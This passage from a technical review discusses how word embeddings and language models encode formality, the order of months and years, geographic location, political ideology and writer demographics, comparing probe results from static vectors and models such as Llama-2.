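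The results for length are similar. Choosing the longer word identified the more formal near-synonym in 63.7% of Brooke and colleagues' pairs, compared with 81.9% for their co-occurrence vectors. Choosing by Latinate prefixes and suffixes was right in only 32.6%, worse than guessing, probably because in many pairs neither word has one, or both do. A system that combined length, word counts and co-occurrence reached 86%, so the vectors add information that length lacks. But no calculation of this kind covers frequency, length and origin together, and they could jointly explain more than any of them alone.

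To separate them, a researcher needs formal words that lack the usual marks of formality. Pavlick and Nenkova's lists contain some:

| More formal | More casual | What the pair breaks |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yeah | The formal word is shorter and more common |
| today | nowadays | The formal word is shorter and more common |
| film | movie | The formal word is shorter and Germanic; "movie" goes back to French |

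The first use for such pairs is as seeds. If the formal word is longer in half of the pairs and shorter by as much in the other half, length largely cancels out when you add up the differences. The same goes for frequency and origin. The seeds should also come from several subjects, and the two words in each pair should be the same part of speech, unlike "breathing" and "respiratory", one of Lyu and colleagues' pairs.

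The test words need matching too. Each formal word should have a casual partner of similar frequency and nearly the same meaning and length, and both the formal and the casual set should include Germanic and Latinate words. Where exact matches are scarce, you can limit the test, as with the Hindi words, to pairs in which frequency, length and origin would all suggest that the casual word is the formal one. Only an axis that measures formality should then rank the formal word higher in well over half the pairs.

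Testing a second language is another way to separate formality from word length and origin, because the overlap between them differs between languages. Brooke and colleagues tried their co-occurrence method on Chinese, where word length is not a suitable measure of formality. Hindi would be a good third case because both its formal and everyday words include some from Sanskrit.

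## Dates and places

Formality ranges between two extremes, so a single direction in the vectors can represent it. Dates and places have more structure, because months repeat in a cycle, years follow one another in sequence, and places spread over two dimensions. Word vectors roughly encode all three patterns. Researchers now have a good explanation of how these patterns arise, but they disagree about what it means when a language model contains them too.

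### Why the months form a circle

A text that mentions June is more likely to mention July than December. Karkada and colleagues assume that the strength of the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March are associated as strongly as August and October. If the association also weakens with distance, the vectors for the months must form a circle.

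The four seasons illustrate why. Suppose the strength of a link, which is roughly the PMI, is 1 between a season and itself, 0.5 between neighbouring seasons and 0.25 between opposite ones. Winter's row in the table of strengths is then 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, and the other rows are the same sequence shifted along. The dot products of the vectors have to reproduce this table, so they must be 0.5 for winter and spring and 0.25 for winter and summer.

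The standard way to find such vectors is to break the table into patterns called eigenvectors, each of which gives every season a score. Take the pattern that gives winter 1, summer −1 and the other two 0. Now replace each season's score with the sum of all four scores, weighted by that season's row. Winter gets 1 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.75 and summer gets −0.75. Spring and autumn stay at 0, because winter and summer cancel out. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.75, which is called its eigenvalue. The table has four such patterns:

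| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |

Each pattern gives one coordinate of a season's vector. To compute it, you scale the pattern to length 1 and multiply the season's score by the square root of the pattern's eigenvalue, so patterns with larger eigenvalues spread the seasons further apart.

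The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The next two patterns put winter at (0.61, 0), spring at (0, 0.61), summer at (−0.61, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.61), which are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order. Their eigenvalues must be equal because moving every season along by one leaves the table unchanged but turns the winter–summer pattern into the spring–autumn one. The last pattern adds a smaller third coordinate, 0.25 for winter and summer and −0.25 for spring and autumn, which bends the circle into the shape of a saddle's edge.

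The weakening with distance matters as much as the symmetry. If opposite seasons had a strength of 0.9 instead of 0.25, the two equal eigenvalues would be only 0.1, and the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 0.9. The vectors would then mainly separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The links between months do weaken roughly exponentially with distance, and the vectors for the months form a circle with the predicted saddle shape. They had to exclude "May" when computing the main axes because it is also a verb. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has the same circle in its internal vectors.

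### Why the years form a curve

Years don't repeat, so the two ends never join. Suppose four successive decades have link strengths of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at distances of zero, one, two and three decades. After centring, the same calculation gives three coordinates, with the largest eigenvalue first:

| Decade | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| 2 | −0.32 | −0.38 | 0.39 |
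| 3 | 0.32 | −0.38 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The decades form a U when plotted on the first two coordinates. The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 form a longer version of this curve, with small kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the links between those years don't depend only on how far apart the years are.

A linear probe can still predict dates that lie along a curve. The first coordinate puts the four decades in order, but the middle gap is twice as wide as the others. Multiplying the first coordinate by 4.4 and adding the third gives almost exactly −3, −1, 1 and 3, which are evenly spaced. Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each extra coordinate adds a faster wave, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line as closely as you like. A probe can therefore predict the year accurately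 by combining coordinates, even though none of them alone increases evenly with time.

Places need more coordinates than dates for the same precision. Karkada and colleagues derive a bound on a probe's squared error that halves when the number of coordinates is doubled for a timeline or quadrupled for a map.

### Deleting the links between the months

The circle does not depend on texts that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues set every link between two months in the co-occurrence table to the level expected by chance, which they describe as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted link strengths.

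This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" more often with "August", so how often a month occurs with such words indicates its place in the year. If 1,000 words are seasonal, a million entries in the table reflect the time of year, and deleting the entries for pairs of months removes only 144 of them.

This works only because the vectors are short. Vectors with as many numbers as the vocabulary has words could reproduce the altered table exactly, including the deletions, but vectors of 1,000 numbers are too short to store the 144 exceptions, so they replace the deleted links with values implied by the rest of the table.

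Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, and the error fell roughly with the square root of the number of words added. This test was favourable because the researchers chose words whose vectors aligned closely with those of the months. But the circle of months also appeared when they used the whole vocabulary.

### Maps from newspapers

The idea that text contains information about where places are is older than word2vec. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, applied latent semantic analysis, an early kind of word embedding that compresses counts of which words occur in which paragraphs, to three samples of newspaper articles from the mid-1990s. Each sample was three to five million words long. They then computed the similarity of every pair of 50 large US cities and arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones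 lay close together.

One axis of the plane correlated with longitude and the other with latitude:

| Source | Longitude | Latitude |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 28 students in Memphis | 0.81 | 0.83 |

These maps are weak. Even the best correlation, 0.61, accounts for only 37% of the variation in longitude, and the students were much more accurate than the maps when they marked the cities on a blank sheet. However, the number of times a newspaper mentioned a city correlated with its population at 0.61 to 0.85, compared with at most 0.51 for the students' estimates.

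Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, and this alone could have produced the map. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion words from the web, counting only how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, so the newspaper format was not the only cause.

Some evidence suggests that embeddings rely more on names occurring together to reproduce a map than to reproduce the calendar. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* describes an experiment that controlled which words co-occurred. Traditional embedding methods could reproduce a map only when the city names occurred together. This seems to conflict with the result for the months, but the other words in the text may explain the difference. Many seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", help fix a month's position, while a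 controlled text may contain few words that do the same for a city.

Karkada and colleagues applied their theory to the 48 contiguous US states. They assumed that the link between two states depends only on the distance between their centres and computed the patterns this implies. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the country, for instance from one coast to the other. Vectors trained on Wikipedia had similar patterns. So did Gemma, after the researchers excluded its strongest pattern, which was unrelated to geography and separated states whose names Gemma splits into two pieces, such as West Virginia, from the others.

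### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

Work on language models began with much larger sets of names. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed Meta's Llama-2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and creative works. They took the internal vector at the end of each name or headline and trained linear probes (ridge regression) to predict the coordinates or date. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Asking for the location or date in the prompt also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) before the name made the predictions worse.

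Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could predict the locations of places even if the model did not represent their coordinates. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country that encodes only whether a place is in it. A probe could weight each direction by the country's latitude, such as 46 for France and 62 for Norway. It would then place every French town at the latitude of central France. The probe would have learned these latitudes from its training labels, not from the model.

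To test this, they trained probes on data that left out a whole group, such as a country or century. For each item, they measured error as the share of all items whose predicted positions were closer to that item's true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Names | Group left out | R² with random split | Error, group included | Error, group left out |
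|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | A country | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | A state | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | A borough | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | A century | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | A decade | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | A year | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

In Gurnee and Tegmark's study, the error for places worldwide more than doubled when the probes were tested on countries held out of training, although it stayed well below chance. In plots, the probes put a held-out country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location.

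The error hardly changed for historical figures. This rules out a model that only gives each century an unordered label, because a probe could not then place a century it had never seen. The result fits a gradual timeline, in which people of the 15th century have vectors between those of the 14th and 16th. But word vectors trained on Wikipedia also place years along a smooth curve, so such a timeline does not require a language model.

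### The same tests with static vectors

Barenholtz repeated two of these analyses, on 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, with static vectors in place of the language model. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors. The static vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variation in coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death. In his own runs, the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, explained 88% of the variation in coordinates and 78% in year of death.

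Averaged word vectors get more than half of the way, partly because about a quarter of the worldwide place names include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", where the vector for "Iowa" is a large clue to the location.

Averaging also has an obvious weakness. Many places and people share names, and the average of "Charles" and "Darwin" contains little about Charles Darwin. A language model can work out whom the name refers to. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a program that gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it links to. This table covers only the names that have such a vector:

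| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

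Once it is clear which person a name refers to, fixed word associations predict when that person died about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 does. The article vectors reach an R² of 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2, a difference that could easily be chance.

The pattern is different for places, where the article vectors match the R² of Pythia, a smaller language model, but have twice its median error. R² depends on squared errors, which a few very large mistakes can dominate, so Pythia is probably close most of the time and occasionally very wrong. The median error of Llama-2 is less than a third of that of the article vectors, which suggests that Llama-2 has much finer information about location.

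The comparison has two limits. First, each article vector is already linked to the correct entity, while a language model has to infer the entity from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the place data. Second, only 63% of the historical figures have an article vector. Llama-2's R² was 0.82 on those figures and 0.68 on the rest, so the table covers the easier names.

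### British spellings and the map

Barenholtz also looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to the names of places further east, west, north or south, excluding country names and other geographic terms. The eastern words included British spellings such as "learnt", "organising", "centred" and "privatisation". The western words included terms tied to American cities and universities, such as "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". "Dengue" and "mozambican" were typical of the south.

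British spelling correlates with longitude because texts about places in the Americas mostly use American spelling, while texts about places further east more often use British spelling. None of these words refers to a location, yet the strongest correlations with latitude or longitude reached 0.45. Barenholtz picked out the most extreme correlations among nearly 16,000 words, so some are bound to be accidental. The words most correlated with northern latitudes included "xerox" and "caterpillar", which he doesn't try to explain.

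In a more controlled test, he removed the directions spanned by a group of words from GloVe's vectors and retrained the probe. Removing country names lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times the drop from removing matched sets of random words. Removing words for compass directions lowered it no more than removing random words did. The probe therefore relies much more on which country a name is associated with than on the name's association with words such as "north" and "south".

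### The right country, or the right century

Barenholtz concludes that what the probes recover is mostly coarse sorting. A predictor that knows only each place's country, and guesses the average position of that country, reaches an R² of 0.96. A predictor that knows only the century in which a person died reaches 1.00, to two decimals. Within countries and centuries, the probes' predictions were in poor order:

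| Vectors | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The figures are correlations between true and predicted values, after subtracting each group's average from both.

For dates, these numbers don't show that the vectors sort people by century. Cut any long timeline into about 30 slices and nearly all the variation will lie between the slices, so a predictor that knows the slice will always look almost perfect. Poor order within a century is also what a blurred timeline would produce. If a well-fitted probe's errors have nothing to do with where centuries begin and end, the correlation to expect within a group is

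r = q / √(1 + q²), where q = (s / S) × √(R² / (1 − R²))

Here s is the standard deviation within a group and S is the overall one. Barenholtz reports that 0.4% of the variation in year of death lies within centuries, so s / S is √0.004, or 0.063. Llama-2, with an R² of 0.78, should therefore score 0.12, and GloVe, with 0.50, should score 0.06. The actual scores are 0.12 and 0.05. A timeline that is quite blurred but has no century boundaries would explain these results. The small effect of leaving out a century also supports this explanation.

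For places, the calculation supports Barenholtz. About 4% of the variation in latitude and 3% of that in longitude lies within countries. An evenly blurred map with Llama-2's R² of 0.88 should give within-country correlations of about 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude, but the actual ones are 0.35 and 0.23. For GloVe, the expected correlation is about 0.18 for both, and the actual ones are 0.06 and 0.05. Both probes do worse than the blurred map would, as expected if they mainly detect the country.

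But that probe was trained on the whole world, and only 3% or 4% of the variation lies within countries, so fitting that part would have reduced its error very little. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's vectors everything predictable from a place's country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what was predictable from GloVe lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains a fair amount of information about where in a country a place lies, most of it absent from GloVe. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places within the US also reached an R² of 0.80 with Llama-2.

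The probes do much worse when large groups are left out of their training data. Every probe failed on continents it had not been trained on. When Barenholtz left out the Americas, the median error in longitude was over 140 degrees for each of GloVe, word2vec, Pythia and Llama-2. For dates, he divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and left out one at a time. R² was −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for word2vec and −0.27 for the article vectors, compared with 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2.

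Here the language models do have a small advantage that better knowledge of names doesn't explain. Much of the loss in accuracy occurred at the ends of the timeline, where the probe has to go beyond its training data. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for the earliest period, which runs from 935 BC to AD 1150, and 337 years for the latest. A curved timeline would cause this problem, because a weighted sum that straightens one stretch of the curve may not straighten the next.

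### Ordering speeches and news

The axis projections of Feuerstein and colleagues had the same weakness. They were reliable only for dates between the seeds.

With three pairs of seeds, the model voyage-lite-01 reached a Kendall's τ of 0.79 on the State of the Union addresses of 1988 to 2019, and OpenAI's ada-002 reached 0.59. If no two speeches tie, the share of speech pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2, which is about 90% for voyage-lite-01 and about 80% for ada-002.

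A president's party could distort such an axis, since the early seeds came from Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush and the late ones from Donald Trump and perhaps Barack Obama. Feuerstein and colleagues therefore also ranked each party's speeches separately:

| Model | All speeches | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-lite-01 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| ada-002 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

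The order holds within each party, so a difference between the parties can't fully explain it. But the comparison between the models means little, because with at most one address a year there are only about 16 speeches per party, and six of them are seeds. If the ranking included the seeds, part of each correlation was guaranteed, since the axis was built with the first seeds at one end and the last seeds at the other.

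The news test has more data and better controls. It covered the world section of a large newspaper from May 2020 to October 2025 and used one vector per day, averaged over the titles and subtitles of that day's articles. When Feuerstein and colleagues took the seeds from the two ends of the period, they left them out of the ranking. In a control that used random days as seeds, seeds sorted by date did much better than unsorted ones, and large sets of sorted seeds also outperformed seeds from the two ends. The signal is therefore present throughout the period and doesn't depend on unusual events at its start or end.

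Chronological order was clearer over long periods than short ones, and an axis worked best when its seeds were close to the dates being ordered. Both results fit a gradual change in what the news covers. Topics in 2020 differed from those in 2025, but they vary almost at random from week to week. Feuerstein and colleagues report preliminary tests in which the order remained after they masked years, events and people's names. Masking these words leaves a lot of related vocabulary in the text, just as a story that never names an emotion still contains words related to it.

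They also projected the names of well-known places using two pairs of seeds. Kendall's τ was 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

Longitude should form a circle, like the months. To test this, Feuerstein and colleagues divided the globe into three segments and ordered the cities in each. They got 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.85 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They think the last figure may indicate a circular representation, but an axis that separates Asian and Pacific countries from the United States would also score well on that segment, particularly since they embedded each city together with its country. A better test would be to compute the main axes of the vectors for cities around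 the world, as Karkada and colleagues did for the months, and see whether the cities form a ring.

### A model of the world, or associations between words

Gurnee and Tegmark took their results as evidence that language models learn representations that reflect the real world rather than superficial statistics, and concluded that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz replied that a probe's accuracy can't settle this, because much of the same information can be decoded from static vectors, which contain only statistics about words.

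Barenholtz is right that accuracy alone does not show that a model has a map. An R² of 0.9 for coordinates is not enough, because knowing only the country gives 0.96. Any such result needs a comparison with static vectors for the same names, which takes very little computing.

The two readings may not be alternatives, because a map can come from word associations and still be accurate. Texts mention nearby places together because the places are near each other, so the statistics of text already contain geography. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) uses word embeddings to argue that people's mental maps of geography don't strictly require spatial computation and can come from general learning of associations. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, though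 that world is invented.

The important questions are then how good the map is and whether the model uses it. The evidence on quality is mixed. Llama-2's map is about three times as precise as that of the best static vectors and has some order within countries, but its probes fail on whole continents left out of their training data. That failure is only weak evidence against a map, because the test requires the probe to extrapolate. Llama-2-7B, the largest model in Barenholtz's comparison, dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, and accuracy rose with model size in Gurnee and Tegmark's tests.

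Gurnee and Tegmark have evidence that a language model uses date information, a kind of evidence that static vectors can't provide. They found a single neuron (one of the model's internal units) in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They had the model continue sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19" while they held the neuron at various fixed values. Changing the value changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. The model therefore uses something like a date when it produces one. This test of one neuron on three works doesn't show that the model uses a timeline more generally, for example to work out whether two people could have met.

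Barenholtz proposes tests that put a property in conflict with the words around it, such as a place whose described location differs from what its name suggests. For example, you could invent a town with a Spanish name, state in the prompt that it lies an hour north of Oslo, and apply a probe trained on real places. Word associations with the name would pull the prediction towards Spain or Latin America. An averaged static vector would mix the name and the description in fixed proportions regardless of the sentence's meaning. Associations between single words therefore could not explain the result if a model consistently put the town in Norway, even when the prompt also mentioned Madrid and Lima.

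## Political parties and the age and gender of writers

The words in a text depend on who wrote it as well as what it is about, so word vectors can encode a writer's party, age or gender in the same way as they encode register.

Studies of such variables differ in how they use labels for the writers. Some attach a label, such as the speaker's party, to every text while training the embeddings. Most train the embeddings without labels and give the labels only to a probe afterwards. A few use no such labels and look for whatever pattern divides the writers. A difference between the groups' vectors proves little if the program had the labels in training. Finding a pattern that matches party without any labels is stronger evidence, but someone still has to work out what the pattern is.

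### A vector for each party

Rheault and Cochrane (2019), in *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora*, trained a version of word2vec on parliamentary speeches from the United States (1873–2016), Britain (1935–2014) and Canada (1901–2018). Like the version that Akama and colleagues used, it predicts a missing word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, here up to 20 on either side. Rheault and Cochrane added another vector to that average, which stands for the speaker's party in a particular parliament. "Labour 2005" therefore has a vector of 200 numbers, just as "inequalities" does. The program scores each candidate w for the missing word by

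score(w) = u(w) · h + α(w)

where h is the average, u(w) is the vector for w as a predicted word and α(w) is a constant for w. If Labour members use a word more often than the surrounding words would lead you to expect, training moves the Labour vector towards u(w).

The program received each party's name but no information about its ideology. Each party had its own vector from the start, so the vectors were expected to differ, but their arrangement also reflected ideology. When Rheault and Cochrane applied principal component analysis to the party vectors, the first component ran from the political left to the right. In Britain it put Labour at one end, the Conservatives at the other and the Liberal Democrats between them. The Conservatives were furthest to the right under Margaret Thatcher, and Labour moved towards the centre under Tony Blair. In Canada the second component separated the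 Bloc Québécois, which wants Quebec to secede, from the other parties.

They then correlated the first component with outside measures of ideology:

| Outside measure | US House | US Senate | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' votes | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | – |
| Expert surveys | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Party manifestos, basic left–right index | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Party manifestos, Cochrane's index | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

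The two manifesto indices use the same documents, so the match depends a good deal on the scoring method. Cochrane's index, which he had developed earlier, also uses a party's positions in previous elections.

The American figure for expert surveys rests on six data points, two parties at three dates, so any component that separated Democrats from Republicans would score very highly. The comparison with votes, which covers 48 Congresses, is more informative. The component put 85.7% of all pairs of House party vectors in the same order as the votes did. About half of those pairs consist of a Democratic vector and a Republican one. A component that only separated the parties would order these correctly and half of the rest by chance, for a total of about 75%. To reach 85.7%, it must also have ordered at least 71% of the pairs within a party correctly, such as the Republicans of 1951 and those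 of 1999. The component therefore tracks how each party moved over time, but less closely than a correlation of 0.92 suggests.

### Government, opposition and the passing of time

A party's language also depends on whether it is in power. Opposition members challenge ministers and ministers defend their decisions, whatever their ideology. In a blog post about joint research, Hirst (2014) warned that this may obscure signs of ideology when a program classifies speeches by their words.

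Rheault and Cochrane tried to filter out the difference between governing and opposition parties by adding more vectors to the average. A vector shared by cabinet members of all parties can absorb the vocabulary that all ministers use, which leaves less of it in the party vectors. For Canada they also added vectors for government or opposition and for the speaker's province. The filter worked only partly in Britain, where the second component still separated governing parties from opposition parties. This may be because the British model had a vector for cabinet members but none for the governing party's other members.

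The Canadian control has a different weakness. Each party vector covers one parliament, and a party nearly always spends a whole parliament either in power or in opposition. Training could therefore add the same amount to every governing party's vector and subtract it from the government vector without changing any prediction. In practice, the government vector probably captures much of what governing parties share, because it is trained on all of them, but it may not capture all of it. Cabinet membership avoids this problem because a governing party has both ministers and ordinary members.

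Vocabulary also changes over a century, and WordFish, an older method that places parties using only word counts, mainly tracked this change when Rheault and Cochrane ran it on the House speeches. Its scores correlated with the votes at −0.03 for 1921–2016, but at 0.83 when it covered only five recent Congresses. Rheault and Cochrane credit their better result to the way embeddings place words with similar uses close together, even words from different eras. But their model, unlike WordFish, also had a separate vector for each Congress, which could absorb the vocabulary of the time.

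Some regional vocabulary remained. The words closest to the right-hand end of the American scale include "bureaucracy" and "free enterprise", but also "Nebraska", "wheat" and "feed grains". The component probably reflects where Republicans come from as well as what they believe.

### Finding ideology without ideology labels

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022), in *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, studied political forums on Reddit from 2013 to 2019. For each year they took 1,000 political terms, such as "abortion", and computed each term's average BERT vector in every forum. They used the same BERT model throughout, so a term's vectors differ between forums only because the surrounding words differ.

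They used the forums' members instead of labels. They counted two forums as linked if enough users took part in both, on the assumption that people mostly take part in forums whose views they share. A program then learned to predict these links from the vectors. It could rotate the space of 768 numbers so that the useful information fell into a few coordinates, and a penalty pushed it to delete the others. Between 6 and 19 coordinates remained, depending on the year. These coordinates predicted links not used in training about as well as all 768 did, with an average AUC of 0.69 against 0.70.

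Hofmann and colleagues call these coordinates the ideological subspace. To check the name, they trained a logistic regression to tell vectors computed from a socialist forum from vectors computed from a conservative one. This step did use labels, but only for the test. The table gives accuracy on held-out vectors, where guessing would give 50%:

| Vectors | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
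|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological subspace | 94.6% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 90.4% | 78.3% | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| All 768 numbers | 88.7% | 84.2% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| Everything outside the subspace | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.4% | 71.7% | 74.6% | 77.5% | 84.2% |

Although the subspace is only a part of the full vectors, it outperformed them until 2016, perhaps partly because it has fewer dimensions. The classifier seems to have had about 720 training vectors (60% of the 1,200 for 600 terms in two forums), fewer than the 768 numbers in each full vector, so it could easily overfit the full vectors.

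Size doesn't explain the collapse after 2016. The full vectors still distinguished the two forums in 2019, so the left–right information had not disappeared. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that Reddit's main political division had become support for or opposition to Donald Trump, and the vectors for pro-Trump and anti-Trump forums separated in the subspace after 2016. The method finds whatever divides the forums' users most, which in some years is not the left–right spectrum and on another site might be country or age.

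The classifier also learned to recognise two particular forums, which may differ in subject and tone as well as ideology. Hofmann and colleagues got similar results with other pairs of left-wing and right-wing forums. Training on one pair and testing on another would be a stricter check.

### Probes for political views in large language models

In most recent work, only the probe is trained on labels. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three small models to produce a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the Congress of 2019–2021. They used ridge regression to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of ideology computed from votes. The inputs to the regression were the outputs of the models' attention heads, which carry information from one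 word to another.

The best single attention head in Llama-2-7b reached a rank correlation of 0.85 on politicians the probe had not seen, and averaging the predictions of 32 heads raised this to 0.87. With shuffled labels, the correlation was about 0.15. Nonlinear probes did no better overall.

Party alone could produce much of this correlation. The two parties had similar numbers of members, and their voting scores hardly overlap. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would reach 0.75. If r is the rank correlation within each party, the overall figure is roughly

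0.75 + 0.25 × r

so 0.87 implies an r of about 0.5. The models therefore do seem to encode differences within parties, but less clearly than the headline number suggests.

Kim and colleagues also applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant for Llama-2, and 0.72 and 0.76 for the other two models. This is better evidence of a general left–right direction, because memorised scores for politicians could not have produced it. But the prompts contain little besides a name, so the probes may only detect what the models learned about famous people and outlets. These results don't show that a model can tell an unnamed writer's politics from the writing.

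*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) compared two ways of identifying an author's party with Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked for the party of a tweet's author, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A logistic probe on its 18th layer had an AUC of 0.945, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 85% if the scores for each party follow bell curves, so asking the model revealed much less than its vectors contain.

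Tam also tried the direction between the average Republican vector and the average Democratic one, which is close to axis projection, and got an AUC of only 0.715. Tam concludes that the model represents party in several dimensions, but the probe also scores tweets along a single direction. More likely, tweets vary in many other ways along the line between the two averages, and the probe learned to discount that variation.

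The 0.945 still needs controls for author identity and topic. Several hundred politicians wrote the tweets, so the probe can benefit from recognising individuals unless the test set contains only politicians who are absent from the training set. In *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media*, Karjus and Cuskley (2023) compared about 1.5 million tweets by 10,986 ordinary Americans, whom they classed as left-leaning or right-leaning according to which news outlets each person followed. The two groups differed in word frequencies, sentiment and some word meanings, but especially in what they talked about. A probe can therefore predict party largely from topic, which is a real sign of party in such data but a poor guide to how someone would write about a fixed subject.

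To test whether the model uses the direction, Tam pushed the model's internal vectors both ways along it while the model completed 150 prompts. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when pushed one way and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed the other. Completions about repealing Obamacare, however, opposed repeal both ways. Tam could not trace some of the quotations that the completions attributed to real politicians. Kim and colleagues did a similar experiment and had GPT-4o rate the resulting essays. The strength of the push correlated with the rated slant at 0.61 for Llama-2 and about 0.4 for the other two models.

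A probe's scores can also mislead on texts unlike those it was trained on. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam ran 84 new prompts through Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. The assistant version wrote balanced answers, yet nearly all its scores fell on the Republican side. A score of zero separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones, and there was no reason for it to mark neutrality in other kinds of text. The earlier version's scores covered a range more than four times as wide, but Tam notes they can't be read as party scores because the probe was trained on the assistant version.

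Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, compared partisan differences in static word vectors with those in language models. They trained separate word2vec models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. In each model they built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, measured the angle between every two axes and subtracted the conservative results from the liberal ones. They did the same with eight language models, which they instructed to answer as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The two sets of differences correlated at 0.64 on average, so the instruction shifts a model's vectors in much the same way as training on partisan text does. Much of the agreement could come from the liberal–conservative axis, which changed by far the most because each side associates its own name with "good".

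### Reviews, Facebook posts and the gender of their writers

Lauscher and colleagues ran an early test of whether language models encode the age and gender of writers. Their data included about 5,000 Trustpilot reviews whose writers had stated their age and gender. They called writers under 35 young and those over 45 old, and left out everyone in between. For gender, they also used 20,000 posts from each of four sources: Reddit, the fitness site Fitocracy, the Facebook pages of members of Congress, and the Facebook pages of other public figures.

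Lauscher and colleagues averaged a model's vectors over each text and trained a small neural network to predict the writer's age or gender, then repeated the test using description length as the measure. With RoBERTa, the average F1 for gender was 80.7% for public figures but only 57.3% for members of Congress. They suggest that formal settings conceal the writer's gender.

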